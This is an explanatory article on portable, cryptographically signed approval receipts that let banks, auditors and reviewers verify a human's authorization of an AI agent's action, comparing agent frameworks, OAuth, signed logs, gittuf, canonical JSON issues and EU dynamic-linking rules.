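# Portable approval receipts: how an authorization for an automated action can be checked outside the platform that issued it

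## What is a portable approval receipt?

A portable approval receipt is a signed record that a named approver authorized a specified automated action, designed so that people outside the software platform where the approval took place can check it. This computer security topic has become more pressing with AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks such as paying invoices or changing access rights. Companies often let an agent prepare a risky action and have a person approve it before it runs. The approval then also matters to outsiders such as a bank, an auditor, or perhaps a court. Most receipt formats for AI agents are proposals from 2025 and 2026, and vendors wrote many of them.

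*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft specification from a company called EMILIA Protocol, gives the example of a wire transfer of 2.4 million US dollars. An AI agent in a company's treasury department, the initiator, proposes the transfer. Company policy requires a person to approve any wire above 100,000 dollars. Here the approver is the controller, who is in charge of the company's accounts. (Schrock's version needs two approvers, but one is enough to show the problem.) The request appears on the approval platform, a web service that an outside firm, the operator, runs for the company. Three and a half minutes later the controller clicks "approve", and the bank releases the money.

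Suppose that six months later the supplier complains that no payment arrived. The wire went to somebody else's account. The controller remembers approving a payment to the supplier's usual account. But the bank received a payment order with the new account number through the agreed channel, and the operator's database has a row showing approval of exactly that order. The row would look the same whether somebody swapped the account number before the controller saw the request, or swapped it between the approval and the payment's release and then edited the row to match.

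In the US, wire transfers fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that if the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the order generally binds the customer even when nobody authorized it. The company may well be unable to recover the money from the bank, which leaves it in a dispute with the operator over what the controller approved, and the operator holds the only record.

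Lawyers who advise on disputes over AI agents' transactions expect proof to decide many of them. In Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays*, the buyer, the merchant, the payment intermediary and the platform each have a plausible account of the same purchase, and who bears the loss may depend on whose account the evidence supports. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* describes an agent whose instructions somebody altered before a payment went out, and asks, "Who can show what the company approved?" Some banks have started to use contract terms that decide who bears the loss without anyone having to find out what the customer approved. According to Hunton's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), JPMorgan Chase's terms from January 2027 provide that a customer who gives an agent access authorizes everything the agent does, and Wells Fargo has adopted a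 similar clause.

### Receipts and platform-bound records

The row in the operator's database is a platform-bound record, meaning outsiders can check it only by querying, or simply trusting, the system that holds it. Schrock describes most human approvals today as clicks in a workflow tool, recorded in a database the operator can change. Even an honest operator whose row is accurate cannot prove its accuracy to the bank. Exporting the row as a PDF does not help, because the bank would still have to trust the row it came from.

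Often the record contains even less. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds enterprise AI products, describes an agent that uses a shared administrator account to make a change. The log shows a service account, but not who wanted the change or who approved it.

With an approval receipt, the controller's device would have signed the amount, the currency and the beneficiary account before the wire went out. Six months later, anyone could compare the signed account with the one on the bank's order. If they differ, the order changed after the approval. If they match, the controller's key approved the account that received the money. Checking this doesn't require the operator's database.

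Others besides Schrock want this. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for systems that intercept agent actions, requires a receipt for every decision, with the approver's identity if there is one and a signature that others can check offline. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask for public comment on questions including tamper-proof agent logs and the link from an agent's action back to a human authorization. The need is officially recognized, but how to meet it is still undecided. Schrock's draft is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind many internet standards, and its status page shows no adoption as of August 2026.

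### Digests, keys, signatures and MACs

A digest is a short value of fixed length that a program computes from data with a hash function. SHA-256, the function in Schrock's format, gives 256 bits whether the input is one payment order or a whole archive. Digests are useful because nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a digest chosen in advance, or two different inputs with the same digest. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) defines both properties. Changing the wire by one cent produces a completely different digest. Two parties who compute the same digest can therefore be confident that they hold the same order. They must start from identical bytes, so formats prescribe a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing the record.

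A key pair consists of a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. A digital signature is a value that the private key produces and the public key checks. Writing H(m) for the digest of a message m:

signature = Sign(private key, H(m))

Verify(public key, H(m), signature) = true or false

Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message without the private key. If the controller's private key is kept on the controller's phone, the operator can store the controller's signature, copy it and forward it to the bank, but cannot create a new one.

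A signature can verify even if the claimed signer did not make it. In NIST's example, anyone can generate a consistent key pair, sign a message with it and claim that the signer was the President of the United States. NIST therefore distinguishes verification, which is the mathematical check, from validation, which also requires assurance that the public key belongs to the claimed signer.

A message authentication code, or MAC, also detects changes to a message, but it has no public half. Both sides hold the same secret:

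tag = MAC(secret, m)

To check a message authentication code (MAC), the checker recomputes the tag with the shared secret and compares the two. This works well between two parties who trust each other, but neither can use the tag to convince an outsider, because anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. Suppose the operator attaches a MAC to the controller's approval. The bank cannot check it without the secret. If the operator shares the secret, the bank can check the tag but can also make one itself, so the tag gives an auditor no reason to believe either of them.

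*aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization system for AI agents, uses receipts of this kind. Each is a QR code containing an HMAC, the most common type of MAC. It can still be checked after a screenshot, resizing or JPEG recompression, whereas a separate signature over an image file fails once any program re-encodes the file. This is convenient for a company checking its own records, but a bank without the secret still can't verify the receipt. The durability also seems to come from the QR code's error correction rather than the HMAC, and a QR code has ample room for a 64-byte digital signature. Schrock rules out shared secrets at every step that a third party has to verify.

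### What "independently verifiable" means

A record is independently verifiable if someone who has it and a few trust inputs can reach a verdict without asking the operator anything. Trust inputs are facts that the verifier must get from a source other than the person presenting the receipt. Once the verifier has them, Schrock's offline check needs no network connection.

| Input | Where the verifier gets it | Whom the verifier still trusts |
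|---|---|---|
| The receipt | Anyone, including a party to the dispute | Nobody: a change to the signed content makes the check fail |
| The approver's public key, or the key behind the company's key directory (a signed list of whose key is whose) | The company, preferably before any dispute | Whoever enrolled the key under the controller's name |
| The approval policy | The company, or a contract with it | Whoever maintains the policy |
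| The verifier's own identifier, to compare with the audience in the receipt | The verifier's own configuration | Itself |
| The public key of the transparency log (an append-only list of receipts), if the format uses one | The log's operator | The log's operator, not to show different lists to different people |

Only the receipt itself can safely come from the presenter. A presenter who also chose the public key could generate a new key pair, sign any receipt with it and pass every mathematical test. A presenter who chose the policy could pick one under which the controller's signature was enough.

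As the right-hand column shows, a verifier who doesn't depend on the platform must still trust other people. A receipt establishes that a key enrolled under the controller's name signed the action, but it is the keeper of the directory who asserts that the name belongs to a particular person. Schrock insists that this keeper should not, by default, be the operator, because an operator in charge of the directory could enroll its own key under the controller's name without having to forge anything. In the wire dispute, the company keeps the directory and is also a party with 2.4 million dollars at stake. A bank would do better to obtain the directory key when it sets up the account than to first ask for it after the money has gone missing, when it would be asking an opponent for evidence.

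### Who relies on a receipt

A relying party is anyone who acts or makes a decision based on a receipt. They differ mostly in how much time they have and what they can access.

A gate is a component that lets an action run only if the required checks pass. For the wire, it would sit in or just before the bank's payment system. In a busy system it has milliseconds to decide, and its decision is of little use after the money has left. Besides the receipt, the gate needs its own live records to check whether anyone has already used this approval and whether today's policy still accepts it, because no signature contains those facts. Schrock specifies these checks in detail but publishes no timings for them.

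An auditor or a counterparty can take days to check a receipt but has no login to the platform. *The EMILIA Protocol* (Schrock, 2026), a companion draft on the wider architecture, describes a relying party that took no part in the transaction and may trust neither of the operators involved. The operator's dashboard is not enough for such a party because it shows the operator's own version of events. The auditor needs the complete receipt as a file, and needs the trust inputs from someone other than the operator.

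The incident reviewer checks the receipt last, months or years after the wire. By then the company may have changed vendors, the operator may have closed, and the controller may have a new phone and a new key, so everything the check requires has to be in the receipt or in an archive. The reviewer is checking whether the approval was valid when it was used. In Schrock's example, the approval expires fifteen minutes after it is issued. A gate that receives it in the sixteenth minute must refuse it, but a reviewer can still use it six months later if the signature and the recorded use of the approval both fall within those fifteen minutes. A receipt that satisfies the reviewer does not authorize a second wire.

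### Four claims that "approved" can cover

When the company, the bank and the operator argue over whether the wire "was approved", they may mean any of four things: that someone approved it, that the approver had the authority, that the wire was sent, or that sending it was right. A receipt is mainly evidence about the first.

Even then, the receipt shows only that a key was used, so it would look the same if a thief took the controller's phone and knew the PIN. It is still far better evidence than a click. Vuppala, in Biometric Update, observes that a confirmation means nothing if the agent can press its own approve button, and recommends that risky requests require something an agent cannot produce, such as a passkey tap (a signature that a person unlocks on a device). "Approved" can also mean that the action fell within a mandate, a standing permission that someone signed earlier. *Agent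 Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for agent credentials, uses separate flags for actions within the mandate and actions that a human specifically approved, and requires the approver's own signature for the second.

An approver's authority depends on the company's rules at the time. If the company had cut the controller's limit to one million dollars the week before, the approval would be invalid even though the signature on the wire was genuine. Checking authority therefore requires the policy and the directory, and the receipt helps only by recording which version of the policy the approver signed under.

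A receipt that proves approval does not prove that the action ran. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026), which proposes a formal definition of authorization evidence, states that it is not equivalent to execution evidence. Vuppala gives the example of an employee who has recorded permission to view a dashboard but can't open it because of a licence restriction. Schrock's final receipt includes a record of consumption, meaning that the executing system marked the approval as used, but Schrock denies that the receipt proves execution. A bank, for example, could mark the approval as used and then fail to send the wire. *AARM* puts the execution result in the same receipt as the approval. The signature then shows that the signer reported a result, but checking whether the money left still means consulting the bank's own records.

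Schrock also says a receipt can't show that the approver understood the action, or that the action was legal or safe. Suppose the new account number came in an email from someone posing as the supplier. The agent copied it into the payment order, and the controller read the order, found nothing odd and signed. Every check on the receipt would correctly pass, because the controller did approve a payment to the thief's account. The reviewer would still learn that the account number was already wrong when the controller signed, and would know to examine the invoice and the email.

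## What do today's platforms keep when someone approves an action?

Most companies that build agents start from a framework, a software library that connects a language model to the tools it may use. If the treasury agent runs on one, the framework pauses it while the controller decides, and the framework's saved data may be all a reviewer finds six months later. Frameworks save what an agent needs to resume, which is much less than a bank needs in a dispute.

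### Agent frameworks

In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a developer can mark a tool as needing approval, either always or under a condition such as a wire transfer above $100,000. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, when the agent tries to use that tool, the SDK holds the call, pauses the run and gives the application a list of pending calls. The application approves or rejects each one and resumes the run. If the decision may take days, the application can save the paused run as text in a file or database and load it later.

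This saved run is the nearest thing to an approval record. According to OpenAI's reference documentation, it includes a set of approvals. Each entry holds the identifiers of the approved calls, or "true" if the application approved the tool for the rest of the run. An entry has no field for the approver's name, the time or a signature.

The SDK doesn't record whether a person was involved. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* allows "a person or policy" to approve, and its sample code prints a notice and then approves the pending call on the next line without asking anyone. The approval entry would look the same if the controller had spent ten minutes reviewing the order.

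Anyone who can write to the developer's file or database can alter the record. The record is text, so it is easy to export, but the recipient has nothing to check it against. It also includes whatever data the application attached to the run, so a company might not want to give it to a bank. A newer version of the SDK may not read the saved run correctly, so OpenAI recommends that developers who expect to upgrade during a slow approval install both versions side by side and use the matching one.

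LangChain's framework LangGraph represents an agent as a graph of steps and lets the developer add a pause at any step. LangChain's *Interrupts* gives the example of an agent that needs approval to transfer 500 dollars. The graph saves its state and waits. To approve the transfer, the application restarts the graph with the value True, and the saved status changes from "pending" to "approved". Any code that can restart the graph can supply that value. A developer can require a fuller reply, such as a decision with a note, and LangGraph will check that the reply has the right form. The developer could also add a field for the approver's name, but the application would fill it in.

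LangGraph keeps a better history than a single row would. After each step, it saves a snapshot of the state, called a checkpoint, in a database such as SQLite, Postgres, MongoDB or Redis, and a developer can read back the whole series. LangChain explains that an edit made through LangGraph adds a new checkpoint and leaves the old one unchanged, so a developer who corrects an account number this way leaves a trace. But a database administrator can bypass LangGraph and change the old checkpoint directly.

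The history can also have gaps. In the fastest of LangGraph's three saving modes, the framework saves only when a run finishes, fails or pauses for input. If the process crashes after the controller's approval has released the wire but before the run ends, the bank has a payment order, while the company's database may still show the request as pending.

Some frameworks store approvals separately from runs. Agno's *Resolve a persistent AgentOS approval record* describes how the framework creates a database record for each required approval, which a client program finds and resolves through web requests. These records are easier to search than saved runs, but they are still rows in somebody's database. This limitation seems to be general. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) audited ten agent runtimes and, based on a reading of their programming interfaces, found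 none that produces an approval record a third party could verify.

### Code reviews and passkey approvals

Software teams were recording approvals long before AI agents. When a programmer proposes a change on GitHub, a code-hosting platform, and a colleague reviews it, GitHub records the reviewer's account, the verdict, the time and the exact version of the code reviewed. Anyone with access to the project can download this record through GitHub's programming interface. A project's maintainers can dismiss an approval, and GitHub, as the operator, could change any part of the record.

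GitHub keeps code in a Git repository, which every developer can copy in full with its history. It stores approvals in its own database, so they don't come with the copy. Programmers can sign the changes they make in Git, but a reviewer approves them by clicking a button, without signing anything, so an outsider has to ask GitHub to confirm the approval.

HYPR AgentPass, a commercial product, comes closer to providing a receipt because the approver uses a key. HYPR runs it as a hosted service with a gateway between a company's agents and their tools. In HYPR's demonstration, an agent at a bank tries to close an urgent incident ticket in Jira, a system for tracking work. The gateway holds the request and alerts the agent's supervisor. The request goes to Jira only after she approves it on her phone with a passkey. According to Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls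 to AI agent workflows*, the gateway also keeps the passwords and keys for the company's tools, so the agent never holds them directly.

In *You May Be Able To See Your AI Agents*, HYPR's chief executive, Simic (2026), gives an example similar to the wire transfer, in which the gateway holds any payment above 10,000 dollars until a supervisor approves it. He promises "cryptographically signed approvals and a complete audit trail".

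How much such a signature proves depends on what the phone signed. In an ordinary passkey login, the phone signs a random value, called the challenge, sent by the website. If AgentPass works this way, the signature shows that the supervisor unlocked her passkey at a certain moment, and only HYPR's database connects that moment to the ticket. If AgentPass instead computes the challenge from the request, the signature also covers the request, and an outsider with the necessary data and the supervisor's public key could check it. HYPR's product page doesn't specify which method AgentPass uses or describe a way to export the signature.

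Even if HYPR cannot access the private key, it can edit or delete the records around the signature. A customer who may need these approvals in a dispute should ask for a sample export before buying and try to verify it without logging in to HYPR.

Proof, another vendor, says its x401 system already produces evidence that outsiders can check. By Proof's own account, reported in Biometric Update, a hardware-protected key signs evidence linking a person's verified identity to the terms they approved, and the service receiving the agent's request can verify that evidence independently.

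### OAuth tokens

Many companies would start with OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens. In OAuth, an authorization server signs the user in, gets their consent where necessary, and issues a token that a program presents to other services. Several extensions bring OAuth closer to approving a single action.

| Mechanism | What it records | Who vouches for it |
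|---|---|---|
| Access token | A program may use certain permissions until a certain time | The authorization server |
| Rich Authorization Requests | The same, with details such as an amount and a beneficiary | The authorization server |
| Step-up authentication | The user signed in again recently, or by a stronger method | The authorization server |
| Backchannel approval (CIBA) | The user agreed to a request on a separate device, and the server granted a permission | The authorization server |
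| Transaction token | Which user or program started a request, as the request moves between a company's internal services | The company's own token service |

Rich Authorization Requests could describe the $2.4 million wire down to the account number. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) can send the same details to the controller's phone. IBM describes a system built this way with Auth0, which makes login software, and Yubico, which makes hardware security keys. When one of IBM's agents proposes a high-risk action, such as one involving $500,000, Auth0's software uses CIBA to send the details to the person who must decide. IBM argues that companies must enforce human authorization cryptographically rather than only log it afterwards.

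Even with a hardware key, CIBA doesn't provide for a signature that the approver can hand to a bank. The approver proves their identity to the authorization server by whatever method the server accepts, and the program that asked for the approval then receives a token, which is the server's statement. If the approver's device did produce a signature, that signature normally stays with the server and may cover only the login.

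Schrock reviews most of these mechanisms and finds the same gap in each. Rich Authorization Requests authorize what a program asked for, but no named person signs the action that ran. Step-up authentication requires a new login but keeps no lasting record of the approval, and transaction tokens expire quickly and identify software rather than a human decision. Schrock is selling an alternative, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting a vendor, because in every row of the table someone other than the approver makes the statement.

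An archived token can still be useful evidence. Suppose the company runs its own authorization server and the bank keeps a signed token with the amount and the beneficiary account. The company would struggle to deny that its server had authorized that wire. The token wouldn't show whether the controller had approved the wire or someone with control of the server had issued the token alone. If the operator runs the server, the token is one more statement by the operator. Many tokens are random strings that nobody can interpret once the server has deleted its record of them.

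OAuth and receipts can work together. Schrock describes a receipt as evidence rather than authorization, and leaves the decision to the authorization server. The server could check the controller's signature before issuing a token for the wire transfer. The bank would act on the token, and the company would keep the signed approval as evidence.

### From an editable row to the approver's signature

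An operator can make its records harder to alter without involving the approver's key. The cheapest improvement to an editable row is a hash chain, in which each log entry includes the digest of the one before it:

dₙ = H(entryₙ, dₙ₋₁)

If somebody edits entry 40, its digest changes and no longer matches the value in entry 41. The operator can hide the edit by recomputing every later digest, which takes a computer very little time. An outsider can detect this by keeping a copy of a recent digest. For example, if the company's auditor saves the latest digest every evening, the auditor can tell if the operator rewrites entries from earlier days. The auditor still cannot know whether an entry was true when the operator first wrote it.

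If the platform signs its log, someone who wasn't watching can also check it. CloudTrail, the activity log of Amazon's cloud service AWS, offers this as an option. It delivers log files to the customer's storage and adds a digest file every hour, listing the digest of each log file from that hour. AWS signs each digest file with its private key, and each one refers to the previous one, forming a chain. Anyone with the log files, the digest files and AWS's public key can detect an altered or missing log file.

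AWS's signature protects against the customer, who holds the log files and might want to change them. An auditor can accept logs from the customer's own storage because the customer cannot produce that signature. AWS itself could sign a false log, so the auditor has to trust AWS instead of the customer.

CloudTrail also records only what reaches AWS. If a treasury tool calls AWS under a shared service account, even a signed log won't identify the controller who approved the call. Receipts signed by an agent gateway have a similar limit because they are the gateway's record of someone else's decision.

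When the controller's device signs the payment order, the operator can no longer invent an approval but can still lose or hide one, so logs remain useful. Schrock's format uses both signatures and logs. The controller signs the action together with the digest of the most recent receipt in the log, and the final receipt includes proof that the log contains it.

### Moving code reviews out of the platform: gittuf

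gittuf, an open-source security tool for Git repositories, shows what it takes to move an existing kind of approval from one side to the other. Suppose a project requires two reviews before anyone changes its main branch, the official version of the code. On an ordinary hosting platform, the platform enforces this rule. An attacker who takes over an administrator's account could switch the rule off, insert a change and switch it on again. A developer who copies the repository the next day gets the code, but has no evidence of whether two people reviewed it.

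gittuf puts the missing evidence in the repository. The project's owners sign a policy that lists the trusted public keys and says how many approvals each branch needs. A reviewer signs a statement that names the branch, its state before the change and a digest of the content that should result. Whoever updates the branch adds a signed entry to a log. All of this travels with the code when somebody copies the repository. To check the history, a developer's own computer goes through the log and tests each change against the policy in force at the time. If somebody altered the code after the review, the digest in the reviewer's statement doesn't match, and the change lacks an approval.

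The hosting platform becomes a place to store files, and developers no longer have to trust it to know whether a review took place. They still have to get the owners' keys from elsewhere. A dishonest platform could also give a newcomer an old copy of the whole repository that lacks the latest changes but whose signatures are all valid.

Reviewers also have to manage signing keys and run an extra command, when they are used to clicking a button. gittuf therefore offers a GitHub add-on that turns the click into a signed statement and saves it in the repository. The add-on signs with its own key, so the statement shows that the add-on detected an approval on GitHub. The record now exists outside the platform's database and anyone can check its signature, but it still depends on GitHub having reported the click honestly. Only signing with the reviewer's own key removes that dependence.

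gittuf's developers report that the extra storage and checking time stay small even for large, busy repositories such as those of Git and Kubernetes. That is encouraging about the computing cost. It doesn't settle whether thousands of reviewers would put up with looking after keys.

### When a platform record is enough

For most approvals, a signed record isn't worth the trouble. A database row takes almost no work to write, and a manager can find every wire transfer above a million dollars from last March with one query. If an employee approves a request under the wrong project code, an administrator can correct the row, whereas a signed record needs a second record to cancel it. Using a database also avoids the work of handing out keys and replacing lost phones.

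A platform record is enough when everyone who might question the approval trusts the operator. With HYPR's Jira ticket, for example, the agent, the supervisor and the team that owns the ticket all belong to the same bank, which can look up who approved what and settle any disagreement. A platform record is also enough for small refunds, where a company would rather pay twice than argue.

The $2.4 million wire is different because the bank, the company and the operator could each blame one of the others. A company can still keep ordinary database rows for all its approvals and require a signature only above a certain amount, or wherever an outsider will act on the result. It can store the signed receipts in the same database, where they are as easy to search as any other row.

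## How is an approval tied to one exact action?

When the controller's phone signs an approval, it signs a digest, and the approval covers only what went into that digest. If the approval software leaves the account number out of the digest, the signature will verify for any account. Schrock's format, the EMILIA Protocol (EP), builds the digest from an action record, which describes the wire transfer, and a context, which describes the approval, including who gives it, which bank may rely on it and when it expires. EP is one company's proposal, but any format for approving a wire transfer would need most of the same fields.

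### The action record

| Field | Value for the wire | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action type | wire.release | The approval would also fit another operation with the same details, such as adding the account to a list of trusted payees |
| Target | Wire 8841 in the treasury system | Somebody could enter a second, identical wire and release that one instead |
| Amount | 2400000.00 | Somebody could raise the amount |
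| Currency | USD | The controller could approve 2.4 million yen and the bank could send 2.4 million dollars |
| Beneficiary account | A digest of the account number | Somebody could swap the account, as may have happened in the dispute |
| Initiator | The treasury agent's identifier | Nobody could check that the approver and the initiator are different |
| Policy | Wires over 100,000 dollars, version 12 | A reviewer wouldn't know which rule called for the approval |
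| Request time | 9 June 2026, 17:21:04 UTC | Two requests to release the same wire, a day apart, would look identical |

Schrock treats these fields as a minimum. Any field the company leaves out can still be changed after the approval. For example, if the record covers the account number but not the bank's routing number, the approval would also fit an account with the same number at another bank. The company should check each line of a real payment order to see whether a thief could profit from changing it.

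### The context that the approver signs

The controller signs the context, which contains the digest of the action record. Without that digest, the signature would show that the controller approved something at 17:24, but not which action. Keeping the action record separate from the context lets several people approve the same action, each with their own context.

The context also contains a digest of the policy, because the policy's name in the action record stays the same when somebody edits the text. Suppose version 12 requires two approvers for a wire of this size. An insider edits the stored text to require only one, obtains the controller's signature, and then restores the original. The signed context contains the digest of the edited text, which doesn't match the digest of the original. Schrock tells verifiers to reject such a mismatch even if the policy's name and version are correct.

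A policy digest is useful to an outsider only if the outsider can recompute it. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), a vendor's draft format for recording which agent actions a policy allowed, describes how to compute the digest. The company hashes each policy file separately, lists the file names and digests in a fixed order, and hashes the list. Hashing the joined files would be simpler, but two files containing "ab" and "c" would then give the same digest as two files containing "a" and "bc".

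The audience is an address that identifies the bank's payment service, and the bank checks that it matches its own identifier. Without this check, somebody could present the same approval to two banks where the company has accounts. Neither bank would notice, because each keeps its own record of used approvals. The field is easy to forget. An earlier version of Schrock's draft mentioned an audience in the abstract but left it out of the example context.

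The nonce is a random value of at least 128 bits, new for every context. Without it, two approvals of the same request created in the same second could be identical, and the bank couldn't tell a new approval from a copy of an old one. The gate still needs its own record of used approvals.

The issue and expiry times, 17:21:05 and 17:36:05 in Schrock's example, limit how long somebody can hold an approval before using it. Without an expiry time, the June approval would still work in September, when the company may have cancelled the order. If the controller has changed phones, the verifier also uses the issue time to determine which of the controller's keys to use.

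When a policy requires two approvers, their contexts also share a random value that the bank, or somebody the bank trusts, issues for that attempt at approval. Suppose the controller signs at 17:22 and the treasurer refuses. The platform asks again at 17:25, and this time the treasurer signs but the controller refuses. Both signatures are valid and unexpired. Without the shared value, somebody could combine them into an approval that the two people never gave together.

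Optional fields include a digest of what the screen displayed and the agent's reason for asking, which may include up to 280 characters of free text. The controller's signature also covers the reason, which proves that it was in the context but not that it was true.

### From the record to the signature

Canonical(x) stands for the agreed byte sequence for record x. The computation has three steps:

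a = SHA-256(Canonical(action record))

c = SHA-256(Canonical(context containing a))

s = Sign(controller's private key, c)

If the controller approves with a passkey, c is the challenge that the phone signs, so the signature covers the payment.

The receipt stores one copy of the digest a beside the action record and another inside the context. If an attacker changes one digit of the amount, from 2400000.00 to 2900000.00, which check fails depends on how much else in the receipt they change.

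| What the attacker changes | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|
| Only the amount | The recomputed action digest doesn't match the stored copies |
| The amount and the copy of a beside the record | The context still contains the old digest |
| The amount and both copies of a | The context has a new digest, so the controller's signature doesn't verify |

To pass the last check, the attacker needs a new signature from the controller's key.

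The attacker could also leave the receipt alone and change the payment order, and every check in the table would still pass. So the bank has to compare the order it is about to execute with the action record. It can compare them field by field, or put the values from its own order into the record and recompute the digest.

### Why canonical form is hard

EP records use JSON, a text format in which the same data can take many forms. These two lines mean the same thing to a program but have different digests:

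`{"currency": "USD", "amount": "2400000.00"}`

`{"amount":"2400000.00","currency":"USD"}`

A database could easily turn one into the other, and a genuine receipt would then fail the check. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, prescribes a single form, which both Schrock and Farley use. JCS removes the spaces between items, sorts the field names at every level, leaves lists in their original order, and sets one way to write text and numbers. The second line above is in canonical form.

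Alphabetical order is ambiguous outside the English alphabet, so JCS sorts field names by their UTF-16 codes, which suits JavaScript and Java. A program that sorts by UTF-8 bytes would reverse some pairs, including a Hebrew letter and an emoji in JCS's test data. This seldom matters because field names rarely contain anything other than plain English characters.

A record might contain the name "amount" twice, first with the value 2,400 dollars and then with 2.4 million. Some programs keep the first value and others the last, so the controller's phone could show 2,400 dollars while the bank pays 2.4 million. JCS forbids duplicate names. Schrock requires verifiers to check for them after decoding, because JSON also lets the first letter of "amount" be written as the code `\u0061`. Schrock's own software runs this check in its test programs but not in its verifier packages, which receive data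 that another program has already parsed. A developer who installs only the package has to add the check.

**Unicode.** The é in a supplier's name can be stored as a single character or as an e followed by a separate accent. The two look the same on screen but have different digests. JCS deliberately leaves text unchanged, so if a database converts one form to the other, the receipt will no longer match. JCS programs must also stop with an error if the text contains only half of a surrogate pair (two code units that together encode one character), because different programs might repair it in different ways.

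Many programs read every JSON number as a 64-bit floating-point value, which represents whole numbers exactly only up to 2⁵³ − 1, or 9,007,199,254,740,991. Above that, different numbers can be read as the same value. If a record stores an account number as the JSON number 9007199254740993, such a program reads it as 9007199254740992. Records naming two different accounts then have the same digest, so an approval for one also covers the other. This is worse than the other problems, most of which make a genuine receipt fail, because it could let a false receipt pass.

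Decimals cause rounding errors, and JCS also shortens 4.50 to 4.5. Rundgren and colleagues therefore advise developers to write money and very large numbers as text in quotation marks. Schrock goes further and rejects any number with a fractional part or an absolute value above 2⁵³ − 1. Farley's draft also relies on JCS, but one of its examples gives an amount as the unquoted number 99.50, which a verifier using Schrock's rules would reject. A record can therefore be valid in one format and invalid in another even when both use JCS.

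Even in quotation marks, the same amount has different digests when written as "2400000.00" and "2400000.0", so the company and the bank must agree on one format. Software can also change text unnoticed. Rundgren and colleagues show a program that reads the time "07:45:10Z" as a date and writes it back as "07:45:10.000Z", which breaks the signature. To prevent this, the program has to keep the original text and convert only a copy.

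Independent programs must reproduce these bytes exactly, so testing matters more than the wording of the rules. Schrock publishes test cases with their expected digests and reports that verifiers in JavaScript, Python and Go agree on them. All three come from the same project, though, so they may share mistakes. A Rust verifier by a separate author passed 164 tests in July 2026, which is better evidence, but more tests have been added since.

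### Signing the bytes as sent

A signer can avoid canonical form by signing whatever bytes it sends. The verifier checks those bytes before interpreting them. Several widely used envelopes work this way:

- JSON Web Signature (JWS) encodes the record as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, and signs the string.
- COSE does much the same for compact binary data, and suits small devices.
- DSSE, an envelope from software supply-chain security, signs the bytes together with a label for their type, so that a signature on one kind of document can't pass as a signature on another.

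The main argument for these envelopes is that they leave less room for error. A JWS verifier can reject a forged record without parsing it, while a JCS verifier has to parse the attacker's data, sort it and write it out again before it can check the signature. Past trouble with XML signatures is another reason for caution. Rundgren and colleagues acknowledge that developers struggled with them, mostly because of complicated canonicalization rules, but argue that JSON is simpler. Their document is informational, not an internet standard.

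Canonical form keeps the record as ordinary data. A company can store it in a database, search it and display it neatly, then rebuild the signed bytes years later. With JWS, someone has to keep the exact encoded string. The bank can also recompute a canonical digest from the values in its own payment order, whereas with an envelope it must open the record and compare the fields.

Signing the original bytes doesn't remove every problem with JSON either. If a signed record contains two amounts, people may disagree about which one applies even though the signature is valid. The rules against duplicate names and oversized numbers are necessary in both cases.

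Two formats that both use JCS can still be incompatible. In Schrock's format, the approver signs the SHA-256 digest of the context, while Farley's format requires signing the canonical bytes directly and forbids hashing them first, because the signature algorithm already hashes them internally. Farley's format also has an older and a newer layout with different signed bytes, and a verifier that applies the wrong layout will reject genuine receipts.

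For a receipt that may matter years later, combining canonical JSON with an envelope seems best. JCS output is valid JSON, so the company can write the record in canonical form, put exactly those bytes in an envelope, and archive the envelope unchanged. The record is unpleasant to read as one long line with alphabetized fields, but any program can display a tidier copy.

### Dynamic linking in European payments

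European payment rules already tie each approval to one payment. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a customer who approves an online payment generates an authentication code, for example with a banking app. Because remote payments carry a higher risk of fraud, the regulation requires "dynamic linking", which connects the code to the amount and the payee.

Article 5, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, requires payment providers to tell the payer the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and changing either must invalidate it. Providers must also protect the information that the payer sees. If malware replaces the payee after the payer approves, the bank should find that the code no longer matches.

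This resembles the controller's signature, but it may leave much weaker evidence. The Commission wanted to stay neutral about technology, so it permits one-time passwords as well as digital signatures. A code that only the bank can check may stop the fraud at the time of payment without giving an auditor anything to verify afterwards.

The code need not contain the payee's account number. Some hardware tokens have only number keys, so they can't be used to enter the letters in an international account number (IBAN). The European Banking Authority's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* allows a bank to use only part of the IBAN, or to leave it out if the bank meets the requirements of Article 5 in some other way. A bank could presumably link the code to a payee entry in its own database, but an outsider would then need that database to check who the payee was.

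Dynamic linking also covers less than an EP record, because it protects the amount and the payee but not the version of the company's policy. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the list of payees, which seems to allow money to be moved between listed payees. A corporate wire may fall outside the rule entirely, since national authorities can exempt dedicated corporate payment systems they consider secure enough. The EU is revising the framework. Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that member states' ambassadors backed a package in April that includes new rules on strong authentication.

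### Binding a value without showing it

Many people may read a receipt, and the company may not want all of them to see the supplier's account number. Schrock lets the company put a digest of the number in the action record instead. The controller's signature covers the digest, so nobody can swap the account without invalidating the signature. The bank can hash the number on its own order and compare the result with the digest.

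A plain digest hides very little. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, so anyone with the receipt can hash them all until one matches. On average this takes 50 million attempts, and an ordinary laptop can make them within a minute. The remedy is a salt, a random value that the company hashes together with the number:

d = SHA-256(salt, account number)

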